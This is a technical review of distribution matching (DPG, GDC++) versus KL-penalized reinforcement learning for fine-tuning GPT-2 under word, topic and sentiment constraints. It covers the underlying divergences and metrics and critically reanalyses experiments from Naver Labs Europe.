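# Distribution matching versus KL-penalized reinforcement learning for fine-tuning language models: the experimental record

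## Two ways to fine-tune a language model toward a reward

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every text. Given the tokens so far (a token is a word or part of a word), the network assigns a probability to each possible next token. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities assigned to its tokens. Training on a large body of writing produces a model that continues text fluently. Fine-tuning trains such a model further to shift what it tends to write, for instance toward correct proofs, faithful summaries or inoffensive dialogue.

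For many goals, nobody can supply enough examples of ideal output, but it is possible to score the outputs a model produces. A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof. A classifier rates the sentiment of a review. A reward model, which is a second neural network trained on human comparisons between texts, estimates how much people would like an answer. Any such score can serve as a reward, and there are two ways to fine-tune a model toward it. The more common is penalized reinforcement learning (RL), which trains the model to maximize its average reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the original model. The other is distribution matching, which specifies the probability the finished model should give each text, then trains the model to reproduce those probabilities.

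Distribution matching for language models came largely from one laboratory, Naver Labs Europe. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman, 2019) introduced the method's main algorithm, distributional policy gradients (DPG). *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) applied DPG to GPT-2 and compared it with KL-penalized RL. Many of the later comparisons come from the same group, which is a reason for caution when they favor the group's own algorithm.

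Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) proved in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* that KL-penalized RL matches a distribution determined by the reward and the size of the penalty. An experiment that compares "RL" with "distribution matching" therefore compares two cases of distribution matching, and it is hard to tell which of their differences produced the result.

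### Reward, gradient and penalty

The base model (the model before fine-tuning) assigns probability a(x) to a text x, and the policy (the model being trained) assigns it probability π(x). The two probabilities are equal when training starts. When the task has prompts, every quantity below also depends on the prompt, and training averages over prompts, but the formulas omit the prompt.

Plain RL maximizes the average reward of the policy's own texts, E_π[r(x)] = Σ π(x)·r(x). The sum runs over far more texts than anyone could list, so training has to estimate its gradient (the direction in which to move the network's weights) from samples. Since ∇π(x) = π(x)·∇ln π(x),

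∇E_π[r(x)] = Σ r(x)·∇π(x) = E_π[ r(x)·∇ln π(x) ].

To apply the right-hand side, we sample a batch of texts from the policy, score each one, and move the weights so that each text becomes more probable in proportion to its score. This is the policy gradient, and REINFORCE is the simplest algorithm that uses it. Because probabilities always sum to 1, E_π[∇ln π(x)] = 0, so subtracting a constant, called a baseline, from every reward leaves the average gradient unchanged. If the baseline is the mean reward, texts that score above average become more probable and the rest less probable, and the gradient estimate is usually less noisy. The experiments repeatedly use two extensions of this method. PPO limits how far one update can move the policy, and GRPO keeps that limit and computes its baseline from a group of answers to the same prompt.

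Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the optimal policy under the plain objective places all probability on the highest-scoring text, or on the few that tie for the highest score. They distinguish this collapse from two better-known problems, bad rewards and poor exploration, because it would occur even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and the search missed nothing. They argue that a full distribution is useful even in translation or summarization, where a single best output might seem to be enough, because it also represents the model's uncertainty, and methods that pool several samples often beat the single most probable output.

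The usual remedy measures drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions q and p,

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x)·ln( q(x)/p(x) ).

The KL divergence KL(q‖p) is the average, over texts drawn from q, of the logarithm of the text's probability under q divided by its probability under p. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and it is infinite if q can produce a text that has zero probability under p. The order of q and p matters because the average includes only texts that q can produce.

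KL-penalized RL maximizes

J(π) = E_π[r(x)] − β·KL(π‖a).

The coefficient β is an exchange rate: one nat of drift from the base model costs β units of reward.

### The target inside KL-penalized RL

Take the base model's probabilities, multiply each by exp(r(x)/β), and divide by the sum Z so that the results add up to 1:

p(x) = a(x)·exp(r(x)/β) / Z.

This is the tilted target. Now compute the divergence of any policy from it:

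KL(π‖p) = E_π[ ln π(x) − ln a(x) − r(x)/β + ln Z ]

= ln Z − (1/β)·( E_π[r(x)] − β·KL(π‖a) )

= ln Z − J(π)/β.

The normalizer Z depends on the base model, the reward and β, and stays fixed during training, so maximizing J is equivalent to minimizing KL(π‖p). If the policy could represent any distribution, the optimum would be p. Korbak and colleagues note that Ziegler and colleagues mentioned this optimal policy in passing in 2019, without a derivation.

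The penalized reward r(x) − β·ln(π(x)/a(x)) contains the policy, so it changes as the weights change, and the full gradient of its average has an extra term, −β·E_π[∇ln π(x)]. This term is zero, so ordinary policy gradients on the penalized reward are correct. The corresponding term for DPG's reward-like quantity is not zero, as the derivation below shows.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley give the theorem a Bayesian reading in which the base model is a prior, exp(r(x)/β) is evidence, and the tilted target is the posterior. They argue that RL without the divergence degenerates while divergence minimization without RL works well, so the divergence must explain the success of KL-penalized RL. This is a good argument for having a target, but it doesn't help in choosing among targets or ways of approaching one. They also concede that the Bayesian view doesn't explain the known regularity that reward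 grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL from the base model during training on human feedback. In his doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) says that distribution matching is strictly more general than RL from human feedback, which is a special case of it.

The theorem is about objectives, so it does not guarantee that a given training run comes close to the tilted target. Some code does not optimize the stated objective. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) examines several implementations of the KL term as a loss function whose average gradient differs from the intended one. The theorem also requires β to be above zero. In training on mathematics and proofs, where a program checks the answers, some developers drop the penalty by setting β = 0, as Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) observe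 in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*. The objective is then plain reward maximization, and the base model is only the starting point.

### Filtered, tilted and moment-constrained targets

Distribution matching allows different target distributions. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) sorts the targets in use by the kind of preference they express: yes-or-no requirements, graded scores, and requirements on the model's outputs taken together.

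For a yes-or-no requirement, let b(x) be 1 for acceptable texts and 0 for the rest. The filtered target is

p(x) = a(x)·b(x) / Z, with Z = Σ a(x)·b(x).

Here Z is the base model's acceptance rate, the chance that one of its texts passes. Suppose a question has one wrong answer, A, and three correct ones, B, C and D, and the base model gives them probabilities 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01. The acceptance rate is 0.40. Dividing the correct answers' probabilities by 0.40 gives a filtered target of 0.75 for B, 0.225 for C and 0.025 for D, while A has probability 0.

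The filter preserves the relative probabilities of the outputs that pass it, so B is still thirty times as likely as D. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) illustrates why this is desirable. Suppose the base model assigns 100 times as much probability to a sentence saying that potatoes were first cultivated in South America as to one saying Africa, and both sentences pass the filter. The ratio is still 100 under the filtered target, so the filter preserves what the model learned about the origin of potatoes. Other distributions that satisfy the same requirement may change this ratio.

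Perfect compliance has a price, and the price is exact. Every acceptable text is 1/Z times as probable under the filtered target as under the base model, so the average log ratio is

KL(p‖a) = −ln Z.

At an acceptance rate of 0.40 that comes to 0.916 nats. Kim and colleagues also prove that no compliant policy can do better. For any π that produces only acceptable texts,

KL(π‖a) = KL(π‖p) − ln Z.

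A policy that always answers B has a KL divergence of 1.204 nats from the base model. Any policy that meets the requirement must diverge by at least 0.916 nats, and discarding C and D adds the other 0.288.

Many experiments report KL from the base model as a measure of damage, but part of that KL is unavoidable, and this part is larger the rarer the required feature is in the base model's texts. In the word-insertion tasks of Go and colleagues, "amazing" occurs in about one in a thousand of GPT-2's texts and "Wikileaks" in about eight in a million. Including the word in every text therefore requires a KL of at least 6.9 nats for "amazing" and 11.7 for "Wikileaks", whatever the algorithm. A policy with a lower KL omits the word from some of its texts.

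Graded scores require the tilted target, which also works with a yes-or-no reward. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and β = 0.2, the tilt multiplies each correct answer's probability relative to the wrong one by exp(5), or about 148. The tilted target is then about 0.010 for A, the wrong answer, 0.742 for B, 0.223 for C and 0.025 for D. The wrong answer would keep a probability of 0.36 at β = 1 and less than 0.0001 at β = 0.1. Kruszewski and colleagues prove that, for a yes-or-no reward, the tilted target converges to the filtered one as β approaches zero. The two targets therefore nearly coincide when β is small, and the choice between them matters less.

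The third kind of requirement applies to the model's outputs as a whole. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia biographies, and only 7.4% of the biographies it generated were about women. They wanted half. Scoring each text individually can't express that target, because a biography of a man is not a wrong answer. If every biography of a woman is rewarded, plain RL pushes their share toward 100%.

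Their solution is to pick, among all distributions in which half the texts mention a woman, the one closest to the base model. It has the form

p(x) ∝ a(x)·exp(λ·φ(x)),

where φ(x) is 1 if the text mentions a woman and 0 otherwise, and λ is a number still to find. The procedure samples texts from the base model, reweights them by exp(λ·φ(x)), and adjusts λ until the reweighted share hits the desired value. With a single yes-or-no feature the arithmetic fits on one line: the odds must rise from 0.074/0.926 to 1, so exp(λ) is about 12.5 and λ about 2.53. Several features get one λ each, and the same formalism can demand that every text be about sport while half of them mention a woman.

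The moment-constrained target has the same form as a tilted one, with λ·φ(x) in place of r(x)/β. Penalized RL with reward φ and β = 0.40 would therefore aim at exactly this distribution, so the claim that RL cannot express such goals needs a qualification. But someone must first work out the value of β, and 0.40 is right only for this base model. With a base model that starts at 20% women, the same setting would aim at 76%. Per-text rewards provide no way to specify the 50% and solve for the β that produces it.

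Even with a formula for the target distribution, one still needs a model that samples from it. If the target is the base model restricted to texts that pass a filter, one can draw from the base model until a text passes, which is exact but slow when few texts pass. A fine-tuned network is fast, but it gives every token a nonzero probability, so it cannot completely rule out texts that fail the filter. Kim and colleagues prove the stronger result that, assuming P ≠ NP, some efficient base models and filters define a target that no efficient token-by-token model can reproduce. Training toward a filtered target therefore only approximates it, and the approximation can err in more than one direction.

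### Forward and reverse KL

Penalized RL minimizes the reverse KL, KL(π‖p), while DPG minimizes the forward KL, KL(p‖π). These two divergences can be far apart, as the table illustrates for the four-answer question. It compares four policies with p, the tilted target at β = 0.2.

| Policy | A (wrong) | B | C | D | Reverse KL to p | Forward KL to p | KL from base | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
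| Base model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 2.09 | 0.86 | 0 | 0.93 |
| Tilted target | 0.010 | 0.742 | 0.223 | 0.025 | 0 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Filtered target | 0 | 0.75 | 0.225 | 0.025 | 0.01 | infinite | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| Always B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | infinite | 1.20 | 0 |

Under reverse KL, a policy that always answers B is close to the target, and the untouched base model is far from it. Under forward KL, the base model is less than a nat away, and the always-B policy is infinitely far. The rankings differ because the two measures average over different texts. Reverse KL averages over the policy's own outputs. The always-B policy produces only B, to which the target gives high probability, so the missing C and D never enter the average. The base model is far away because 60% of its outputs are an answer to which the target gives only 1%. Forward KL averages over the target's outputs,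 which include C and D, and the always-B policy gives these zero probability. Machine-learning writers therefore call reverse KL "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering".

Forward KL can be infinite even for a distribution close to p. The filtered target's forward KL is also infinite, although the target differs from p only in dropping a wrong answer that has 1% of the probability. Real networks never give an answer exactly zero probability, so their forward KL is finite. A policy with 0.9898 on B, 0.01 on A and 0.0001 each on C and D has a reverse KL of 0.28 and a forward KL of 1.64, which is still almost twice the base model's forward KL.

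On the penalized objective J, the base model scores 0.40, always-B scores 0.76 and the tilted target scores 0.82. Complete collapse onto one answer therefore achieves six-sevenths of the available gain. The remaining gap of 0.06 is β times the reverse KL of 0.30, and it narrows as β shrinks, to about 0.014 at β = 0.05. Kruszewski and colleagues make the same point through the gradient, where the reward term dominates as β shrinks and little pull remains toward the variety in the target.

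If the policy can represent the target exactly, the forward and reverse KL both have their only minimum there, so the reverse KL does not in itself have a collapsed optimum. The two objectives lead to different policies when the policy cannot represent the target or when training stops before reaching it, which is nearly always the case in practice.

The reverse KL from any network to a filtered target is infinite, because the network gives some probability to unacceptable texts, so Go and colleagues leave that pairing out of their experiments. Penalized RL with a yes-or-no reward always has a tilted target.

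The words "forward" and "reverse" can also describe the penalty toward the base model. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) uses them this way, with forward meaning KL(a‖π) and reverse meaning KL(π‖a), and finds reverse better for mathematical reasoning in a small Qwen model. That result compares penalties and has no direct bearing on which divergence to minimize toward a target.

### The DPG gradient

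DPG starts from the forward KL. Splitting the logarithm gives KL(p‖π) = Σ p(x)·ln p(x) − Σ p(x)·ln π(x), and only the last sum depends on the policy. Hence

∇KL(p‖π) = −Σ p(x)·∇ln π(x) = −E_p[ ∇ln π(x) ].

If samples from the target were available, following this gradient would be ordinary supervised training on them. Usually there are none, or too few. But one can compute the unnormalized score of any given text, a(x)·b(x) for instance, and one can sample from the policy. Multiplying and dividing by π(x) turns the average over the target into an average over the policy:

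∇KL(p‖π) = −E_π[ (p(x)/π(x))·∇ln π(x) ].

This is importance sampling, which draws samples from the available distribution and weights each one by how much more likely it is under the target distribution. The result has the same form as a policy gradient with p(x)/π(x) in place of the reward, so this ratio is called a pseudo-reward.

The pseudo-rewards don't behave like an ordinary reward, though. Suppose training toward the filtered target has brought the policy's probabilities to 0.01 for A, 0.90 for B, 0.08 for C and 0.01 for D. The pseudo-rewards are then 0 for A, 0.83 for B, 2.8 for C and 2.5 for D. Their average under the policy is 1, so subtracting that average as a baseline leaves B at −0.17. B is a correct answer, but DPG lowers its probability because the policy already produces it more often than the target does. REINFORCE would give B the same reward of 1 as C and D, and nothing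 would counteract its 90% share.

It is tempting to describe DPG as RL with an unusual reward. Korbak and colleagues show why that is wrong. The pseudo-reward contains the policy, so the gradient of its average has two terms: the one that DPG follows, and one for the change in the pseudo-reward itself. In KL-penalized RL the corresponding extra term is zero. Here it is not. In fact it cancels the first term exactly, because

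E_π[ p(x)/π(x) ] = Σ p(x) = 1

for every policy that gives some probability to each text in the target. The average pseudo-reward is the same for a good policy and a poor one, and there is nothing to maximize. DPG keeps one half of a gradient whose whole is zero, and that half happens to be the gradient of the forward KL.

The formula requires p(x), which depends on the normalizer Z. One can estimate Z by averaging the unnormalized score divided by π(x) over samples, or omit it, as Khalifa and colleagues did, since a constant factor only rescales the step size. Their variant samples from a frozen copy of an earlier policy and replaces the copy only when the current policy is closer to the target, as measured by estimated forward KL. Korbak and colleagues later added the baseline because the weights p(x)/π(x) can vary widely, which makes the gradient noisy. If all samples come from the base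 model and the target is a filtered distribution, DPG becomes rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which generates many texts, keeps those that pass the filter, and trains on them. Other divergences lead to the same gradient formula with a different function of p(x)/π(x) as the weight.

### How the experiments measure diversity and success

Success is easy to measure by the average reward or the share of texts that meet the requirement. Diversity is harder to measure, and every metric in use misses some aspect of it.

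Entropy, −Σ π(x)·ln π(x), is high when the policy spreads probability over many texts and zero when it always writes the same one. Go and colleagues divide entropy by the number of tokens so that long texts don't seem more diverse just because they are long. Entropy can fall without the policy collapsing. In the table above, it drops from 0.93 to 0.64 between the base model and the filtered target only because the wrong answer has been removed.

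Distinct-n measures repetition within a text by dividing the number of different runs of n tokens by the total number of such runs. It cannot detect a policy that writes the same sentence in ten thousand samples if the sentence itself contains no repetition. Khalifa and colleagues therefore added Self-BLEU, which measures how much each sample overlaps with the others, so a high score is bad. When a policy scores well on Distinct-n but badly on Self-BLEU, each sample contains little repetition, but the samples closely resemble one another.

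KL from the base model, KL(π‖a), reflects both drift and loss of variety, because a policy that concentrates on a few texts must give them far more probability than the base model did. It is easy to estimate from the policy's own samples. The floor of −ln Z limits comparisons across tasks, and even within a task, comparisons are fair only between policies that comply about equally often. Distribution-matching papers often also report the forward KL to their target, which directly tests whether training achieved its aim. This measure favors DPG in comparisons with PPO, because DPG, unlike PPO, is trained to minimize it.

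For problems with checkable answers the usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k samples solves. The obvious estimate takes the observed success rate p̂ on a problem and computes 1 − (1 − p̂)^k, which comes out too low on average. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, use an unbiased one. Generate n samples, with n at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute

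pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k samples drawn from the n without replacement are all failures. With one success in four samples and k = 2, this gives 0.50; the naive formula gives 0.44.

Researchers read pass@1 as accuracy and pass@k at large k as coverage. Coverage is less closely tied to diversity than it appears. On the four-answer question, always-B solves the problem at every k, and never answering C or D doesn't lower its score. Variety helps only on problems where the policy's most likely answer is wrong. Compare a base model that solves every problem 40% of the time with a policy that always solves half the problems and never solves the other half. At k = 1, the policy scores 0.50 and the base model 0.40. The base model rises to 0.64 at k = 2 and 0.98 at k = 8, while the policy stays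 at 0.50.

### Target, divergence, optimizer

When two fine-tuning methods give different results, the cause can be the target, the divergence used to compare the policy with the target, or the optimizer that reduces that divergence. Go and colleagues criticize earlier work for mostly failing to separate the form of the target from the algorithm that approximates it. In a typical comparison, PPO approximates a tilted target by minimizing the reverse KL, while DPG approximates a filtered target by minimizing the forward KL. The target, divergence and optimizer all differ, so a gap in diversity between the two methods could come from any one of these or from several together.

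The target distribution depends on β, so a comparison against penalized RL at a single value of β is weak evidence about RL in general. The target can also move during training. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) classifies current methods by whether it does. Supervised fine-tuning and distillation from a teacher model have fixed targets. In the paper's analysis, plain RL with a yes-or-no reward and no penalty has an implicit target that changes with the policy, because it is the current policy with its wrong answers filtered out. If the policy loses a correct answer, the target loses it too, and no term tied to the base model restores it.

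Distillation provides an unusually clean test of the divergence because the target is the same teacher in both directions. In classical distillation, a student model trains on the teacher's texts, which minimizes the forward KL. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the texts and learns to match the teacher's probabilities on them, which minimizes the reverse KL. The two methods still differ in gradient noise as well as divergence. Huang and colleagues show that the on-policy gradient is less noisy when student and teacher are close, but can be far noisier when they are distant.

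The optimizer covers everything else: baselines, clipping, batch size, learning rate, the number of samples, where the samples come from, and when training stops. These choices have changed the outcome of published comparisons. In one GPT-2 task, Korbak and colleagues ran DPG with and without a baseline, keeping the target, the divergence, and the batch size of 256 the same. With the baseline, half of the policy's texts contained the required word after a million samples, a share the policy never reached without it.

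## GPT-2 under word, topic and sentiment constraints: DPG against REINFORCE and PPO

Khalifa and colleagues published the first direct comparison in 2020. Their base model, GPT-2 small (117 million parameters), wrote short texts without a prompt. Each of the 17 tasks imposed a yes-or-no requirement on every text. Nine required a particular word, ranging from "US", which appears in about 7 in 1,000 of the base model's texts, to "amusing", which appears in about 6 in 100,000. Four required at least one word from a topic list, such as kitchen or politics. The other four required a classifier to label the text positive, very positive, very negative or clickbait.

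DPG, which trained toward the filtered target, was compared with three RL methods. The first was plain REINFORCE, which maximized the yes-or-no reward b(x) with no penalty. The second was PPO, which maximized b(x) minus a KL penalty. It appears in the result tables as "Ziegler", after Ziegler and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-2 this way in 2019. The third was REINFORCE with a(x)·b(x) as its reward.

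That last method has the same information as DPG, since its reward, a(x)·b(x), is the filtered target before normalization, but it still collapsed. On the "very positive" task, all 10,000 sampled texts began with the same newspaper appeal, "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" The average reward is highest for a policy that always writes the single most probable acceptable text, and this sentence was apparently that text or close to it. So a well-chosen target distribution does not prevent collapse if the algorithm maximizes the target's probabilities as a reward, without dividing them by the policy's own probabilities as DPG does.

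PPO did better than this, but on the same task 4,418 of its 10,000 texts were the newspaper appeal and another 3,560 were a second newspaper slogan. Khalifa and colleagues found a similar loss of variety across samples in 5 of the 17 tasks. The KL penalty probably allows this because web pages repeat such sentences word for word, so GPT-2 gives them a far higher probability than an ordinary text of the same length. Suppose the base model writes the appeal once in 10,000 texts. If a policy writes it 44% of the time, the appeal adds 0.44·ln(0.44/0.0001), or about 3.7 nats, to the KL divergence. An ordinary 40-token text with a base probability of e^−120 would add about 52 nats at the same frequency. A penalty can therefore easily prevent collapse onto an arbitrary text and still allow collapse onto a memorized sentence.

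Averaged over the 17 tasks, PPO met the requirement slightly more often than DPG, while DPG stayed closer to GPT-2 and scored better on diversity. DPG also used the widest vocabulary when Khalifa and colleagues counted token frequencies only in texts that satisfied the requirement, using 4,000 texts per task, or 68,000 for each method. This count excluded texts that ignored the requirement, which could have raised DPG's diversity scores if they were ordinary, varied GPT-2 output.

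The 2020 setup also favored DPG by training it on eight times as many texts as PPO. All methods used the same learning rate and number of updates, but DPG's batches held 2,048 texts and PPO's held 256.

### Why DPG stops short of full compliance

When training ended, DPG's average satisfaction (the share of texts that meet the requirement) was still rising and well below 100%. Khalifa and colleagues suspected that the difficulty came from the task as much as from the algorithm, and tested this with ordinary supervised training. They sampled a million texts from GPT-2, which took about 48 hours, and kept the 4,600 that contained "amazing", which are exact samples from the filtered target. They held out 500 for validation and trained GPT-2 on the rest. When validation loss was lowest, only 56% of the fine-tuned model's texts contained the word, and this share rose further only as the model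 began to overfit.

The 56% is not a ceiling, since DPG later reached 69% on the same word, and a training set of about 4,100 texts is small. But the forward KL does give a reason to expect such a plateau. Let s be the policy's satisfaction, and let π₊ be the policy restricted to its acceptable texts. For a filtered target,

KL(p‖π) = −ln s + KL(p‖π₊).

At s = 0.56, complying every time would reduce the term −ln s by only 0.58 nats. A step that raises compliance therefore still increases the forward KL if it makes the acceptable texts diverge from the target's by more than 0.58 additional nats. This gives the policy fairly little incentive to eliminate the remaining failures, which matter a great deal to a user who wants the word in every text.

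### The adaptive proposal and the baseline

DPG samples from a frozen copy of the model, which Khalifa and colleagues call the proposal, q. The proposal starts as the base model, and each text x drawn from it has the weight P(x)/q(x), where P(x) = a(x)·b(x).

Replacing q with a better policy during training helps most when the requirement is rare. If 2 texts in 10,000 contain the required word, only about one in ten batches of 512 from the base model contains it, and the other batches give a gradient of zero. Once q has learned to write the word, nearly every batch gives a useful gradient. Khalifa and colleagues compared adaptive and fixed proposals on "US", "Paris" and "Vampire", with three random seeds each. The adaptive version converged faster, and the difference was larger for rarer words. Measuring closeness to the target distribution by total variation distance (half the sum of the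 absolute differences in probability) worked about as well as forward KL.

Korbak and colleagues added the baseline in 2022. The weight becomes

P(x)/q(x) − Z·π(x)/q(x).

Its average over q is Z − Z = 0. The factor π(x)/q(x) corrects for drawing the texts from q instead of the policy. Unlike the mean reward in RL, Z does not change with the policy, so all the texts sampled since training began can be used to estimate it.

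At the start of training, the policy, the proposal and the base model are identical, so the weight reduces to b(x) − Z. This is REINFORCE with a mean-reward baseline, so both methods initially update the policy in the same direction and diverge only as it changes. Once the policy and the proposal have both reached the target, the baseline makes every weight exactly zero. Without it, every text has weight Z, and the resulting updates cancel on average but not within a finite batch, so the policy keeps moving away from the target.

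Korbak and colleagues confirmed on two tasks, with three seeds each, that the baseline makes the gradient less noisy. It also makes small batches usable. With the baseline, training in batches of 256 took a quarter as many texts to reach 50% satisfaction of the "amazing" constraint as training in batches of 2,048. They call the original method GDC (Generation with Distributional Control) and the version with the baseline GDC++.

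### The 2022 results

The 2022 comparison used six yes-or-no tasks: the words "amazing" and "WikiLeaks", word lists for science and politics, and classifiers for positive and negative sentiment. The base model was again GPT-2 small. Every text was 40 tokens long, and every method used batches of 512, which removed the earlier imbalance. Each run took about five days on two GPUs.

The table gives final satisfaction, KL from the base model in nats, and Self-BLEU-5, which is higher when samples are more alike. The base model's Self-BLEU-5 is 0.80 to 0.82. REINFORCE reached a satisfaction of 1.00 on all six tasks.

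| Task | REINFORCE: KL | PPO: satisfaction | PPO: KL | PPO: Self-BLEU-5 | GDC++: satisfaction | GDC++: KL | GDC++: Self-BLEU-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "amazing" | 78.4 | 0.82 | 5.88 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 4.74 | 0.87 |
| "WikiLeaks" | 117.2 | 0.68 | 6.03 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 7.53 | 0.91 |
| Science words | 66.7 | 1.00 | 5.88 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 2.11 | 0.86 |
| Politics words | 65.1 | 1.00 | 5.92 | 0.92 | 0.49 | 1.35 | 0.87 |
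| Positive sentiment | 80.1 | 0.98 | 5.98 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 1.88 | 0.87 |
| Negative sentiment | 70.4 | 0.95 | 6.00 | 0.92 | 0.51 | 1.63 | 0.88 |

REINFORCE reached a perfect score, but its KL was 65 to 117 nats, and the damage to its language is obvious without a careful statistical test. For politics it produced "the state of the state of the state", for science "data of data of data", and for positive sentiment the word "charm" repeated between commas. For "WikiLeaks", a single text about a "committee chair committee chair" appeared 570 times in 10,000 samples. Its texts for "amazing" and for negative sentiment contain few repeated phrases but are still nonsense, strings of superlatives or insults with no grammar.

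PPO's texts are mostly fluent and, at a glance, hard to distinguish from DPG's. The exception is positive sentiment, where the newspaper appeal from 2020 reappeared 992 times in 10,000 texts. Self-BLEU-5 barely reflects this repetition, since it is 0.91 on that task and 0.92 on two tasks where the published samples show no such repeats. The two methods differ by at most 0.05 on this measure across the six tasks, and PPO is slightly better on "WikiLeaks". DPG's texts also have flaws. One of the five science texts that Korbak and colleagues print for GDC++ keeps returning to the claim that fashion is no longer a matter of fashion.

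PPO leads in constraint satisfaction in five tasks, by a wide margin in four. The main evidence for DPG is therefore its lower KL divergence from the base model in every task except "WikiLeaks".

### Six nats for every task

The KL figures for PPO all fall between 5.88 and 6.03 because the experiments in both papers used a KL goal of 6.0 nats for every task. PPO's penalty coefficient β started at 0.2, and a controller lowered it whenever the policy's KL from the base model was below the goal and raised it whenever the KL was above.

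The tasks differ in how much drift they need. The minimum for full compliance is −ln Z, which equals the base model's forward KL to the filtered target. Korbak and colleagues report this KL as 2.79 nats for science words, 2.65 for politics, 2.06 for positive sentiment, 2.14 for negative sentiment, 6.02 for "amazing" and 8.54 for "WikiLeaks". These figures are rough, since Go and colleagues' word frequencies imply higher minimums for the two single words. Six nats of drift is therefore about right for "amazing", too little for "WikiLeaks", and two to three times too much for the other four tasks.

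On those four tasks, the controller's KL target of 6 nats conflicts with the penalized objective. The optimum of KL-penalized RL is the tilted target, and with a yes-or-no reward its KL from the base model is at most −ln Z, however small β becomes. For science words the limit is 2.79 nats. Because the measured KL was below 6, the controller kept lowering β, and the policy could reach 5.88 only by moving away from the objective's optimum for any β. At the initial β of 0.2, the tilted target for science words has a satisfaction of 0.91 and a KL of 2.2 nats, which is nearly the same drift as GDC++ with far better compliance. A PPO run with β held at 0.2 would fall short of that optimum, as GDC++ fell short of its own, but nobody ran one.

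It is possible to correct roughly for the difference in satisfaction. The least KL with which any policy can reach satisfaction s, starting from an acceptance rate Z, is

s·ln(s/Z) + (1−s)·ln((1−s)/(1−Z)).

A policy achieves this minimum if it multiplies the probabilities of all acceptable texts by one factor and those of all other texts by another. Any KL beyond the minimum comes from changing the relative probabilities of texts within either group. The next table applies the formula to the published results, with Z calculated from the −ln Z values above.

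| Task | Full compliance needs | PPO: least KL for its satisfaction | PPO: excess | GDC++: least KL for its satisfaction | GDC++: excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "amazing" | 6.02 | 4.5 | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| "WikiLeaks" | 8.54 | 5.2 | 0.8 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| Science words | 2.79 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Politics words | 2.65 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Positive sentiment | 2.06 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
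| Negative sentiment | 2.14 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 0.5 | 1.2 |

The excess for GDC++ is between 0.7 and 1.5 nats on every task. PPO's excess is in the same range on the two single-word tasks, where the six-nat goal was at or below what full compliance needs, but it is between 3.1 and 4.2 nats on the tasks where the goal was too high. This strongly suggests that most of PPO's extra drift came from the controller's setting rather than from KL-penalized RL itself. GDC++ was also inefficient in absolute terms. On science words, it reached 54% compliance at 2.11 nats, while the best possible policy would reach about 88% at the same divergence.

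A fair comparison would train PPO at several fixed values of β, save DPG at several points in training, and compare satisfaction and diversity at equal KL. Neither paper did this. The "amazing" constraint comes closest, since the two methods have similar excesses there, and it offers some support for DPG. The forward KL to the filtered target is 4.56 for PPO and 2.10 for GDC++. Subtracting −ln s, the part due to incomplete compliance, leaves 4.4 and 1.7. PPO's texts seem to miss more of the variety in the target, as one would expect from a method that minimizes the reverse KL. But this measure uses DPG's target, while PPO was trained toward a tilted target whose β kept changing.

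The forward KL estimates also need care. The published value for PPO on "WikiLeaks" is 0.00, which is impossible because, with a satisfaction of 0.68, the forward KL from the filtered target must be at least −ln 0.68, or 0.39. The value for REINFORCE on the same task is 8.00, which would put a policy that endlessly repeats "committee chair" closer to the target than plain GPT-2, at 8.54. Both errors are on the task with the rarest word, plausibly because the samples used for the estimates contained too few acceptable texts, or none. The estimates for the common topics are less doubtful. PPO's forward KL on those topics is between 5.7 and 8.5, more than twice the base model's, and GDC++'s is between 1.66 and 2.01.

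The table has no error bars. Korbak and colleagues say they omitted them because they found negligible variance across seeds and because repeating such runs takes substantial resources. The first reason is hard to reconcile with their remark that PPO's training was very unstable, since the final value of a fluctuating run depends on when it stops.

*Debiasing large pretrained language models using distributional control*, Naver Labs Europe's own summary of the 2020 work, claims that DPG outperformed strong baselines in drift from the original model, text quality and diversity. All of this holds against REINFORCE, by margins that different settings are unlikely to reverse. Against PPO, the claimed advantage in drift mostly reflects the six-nat KL goal. There is little evidence that DPG's text was better than PPO's, because the main metrics include no human ratings and the experiments used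 an outside model to compare fluency only with two non-RL methods. The evidence for greater diversity is stronger. DPG had a wider vocabulary among acceptable texts in 2020, and PPO repeated newspaper sentences in both years, though the high KL goal may also have encouraged those repeats.

### Constraints on the whole set of outputs

Both papers also tested DPG, but not RL, on tasks that set a target for the proportion of texts with some property. These tasks used the GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies. In 2020 DPG raised the model's share of biographies about women from 7.4% to 36.7%, short of the 50% target. In another task Khalifa and colleagues set targets for four topics at once. Art rose from 10.9% to 31.6%, against a target of 40%. Science, initially the rarest topic, had the largest shortfall, rising from 1.5% to 20.1% against the same target. Business fell from 10.9% to 10.2%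 and sports fell from 19.5% to 11.9%, each against a target of 10%.

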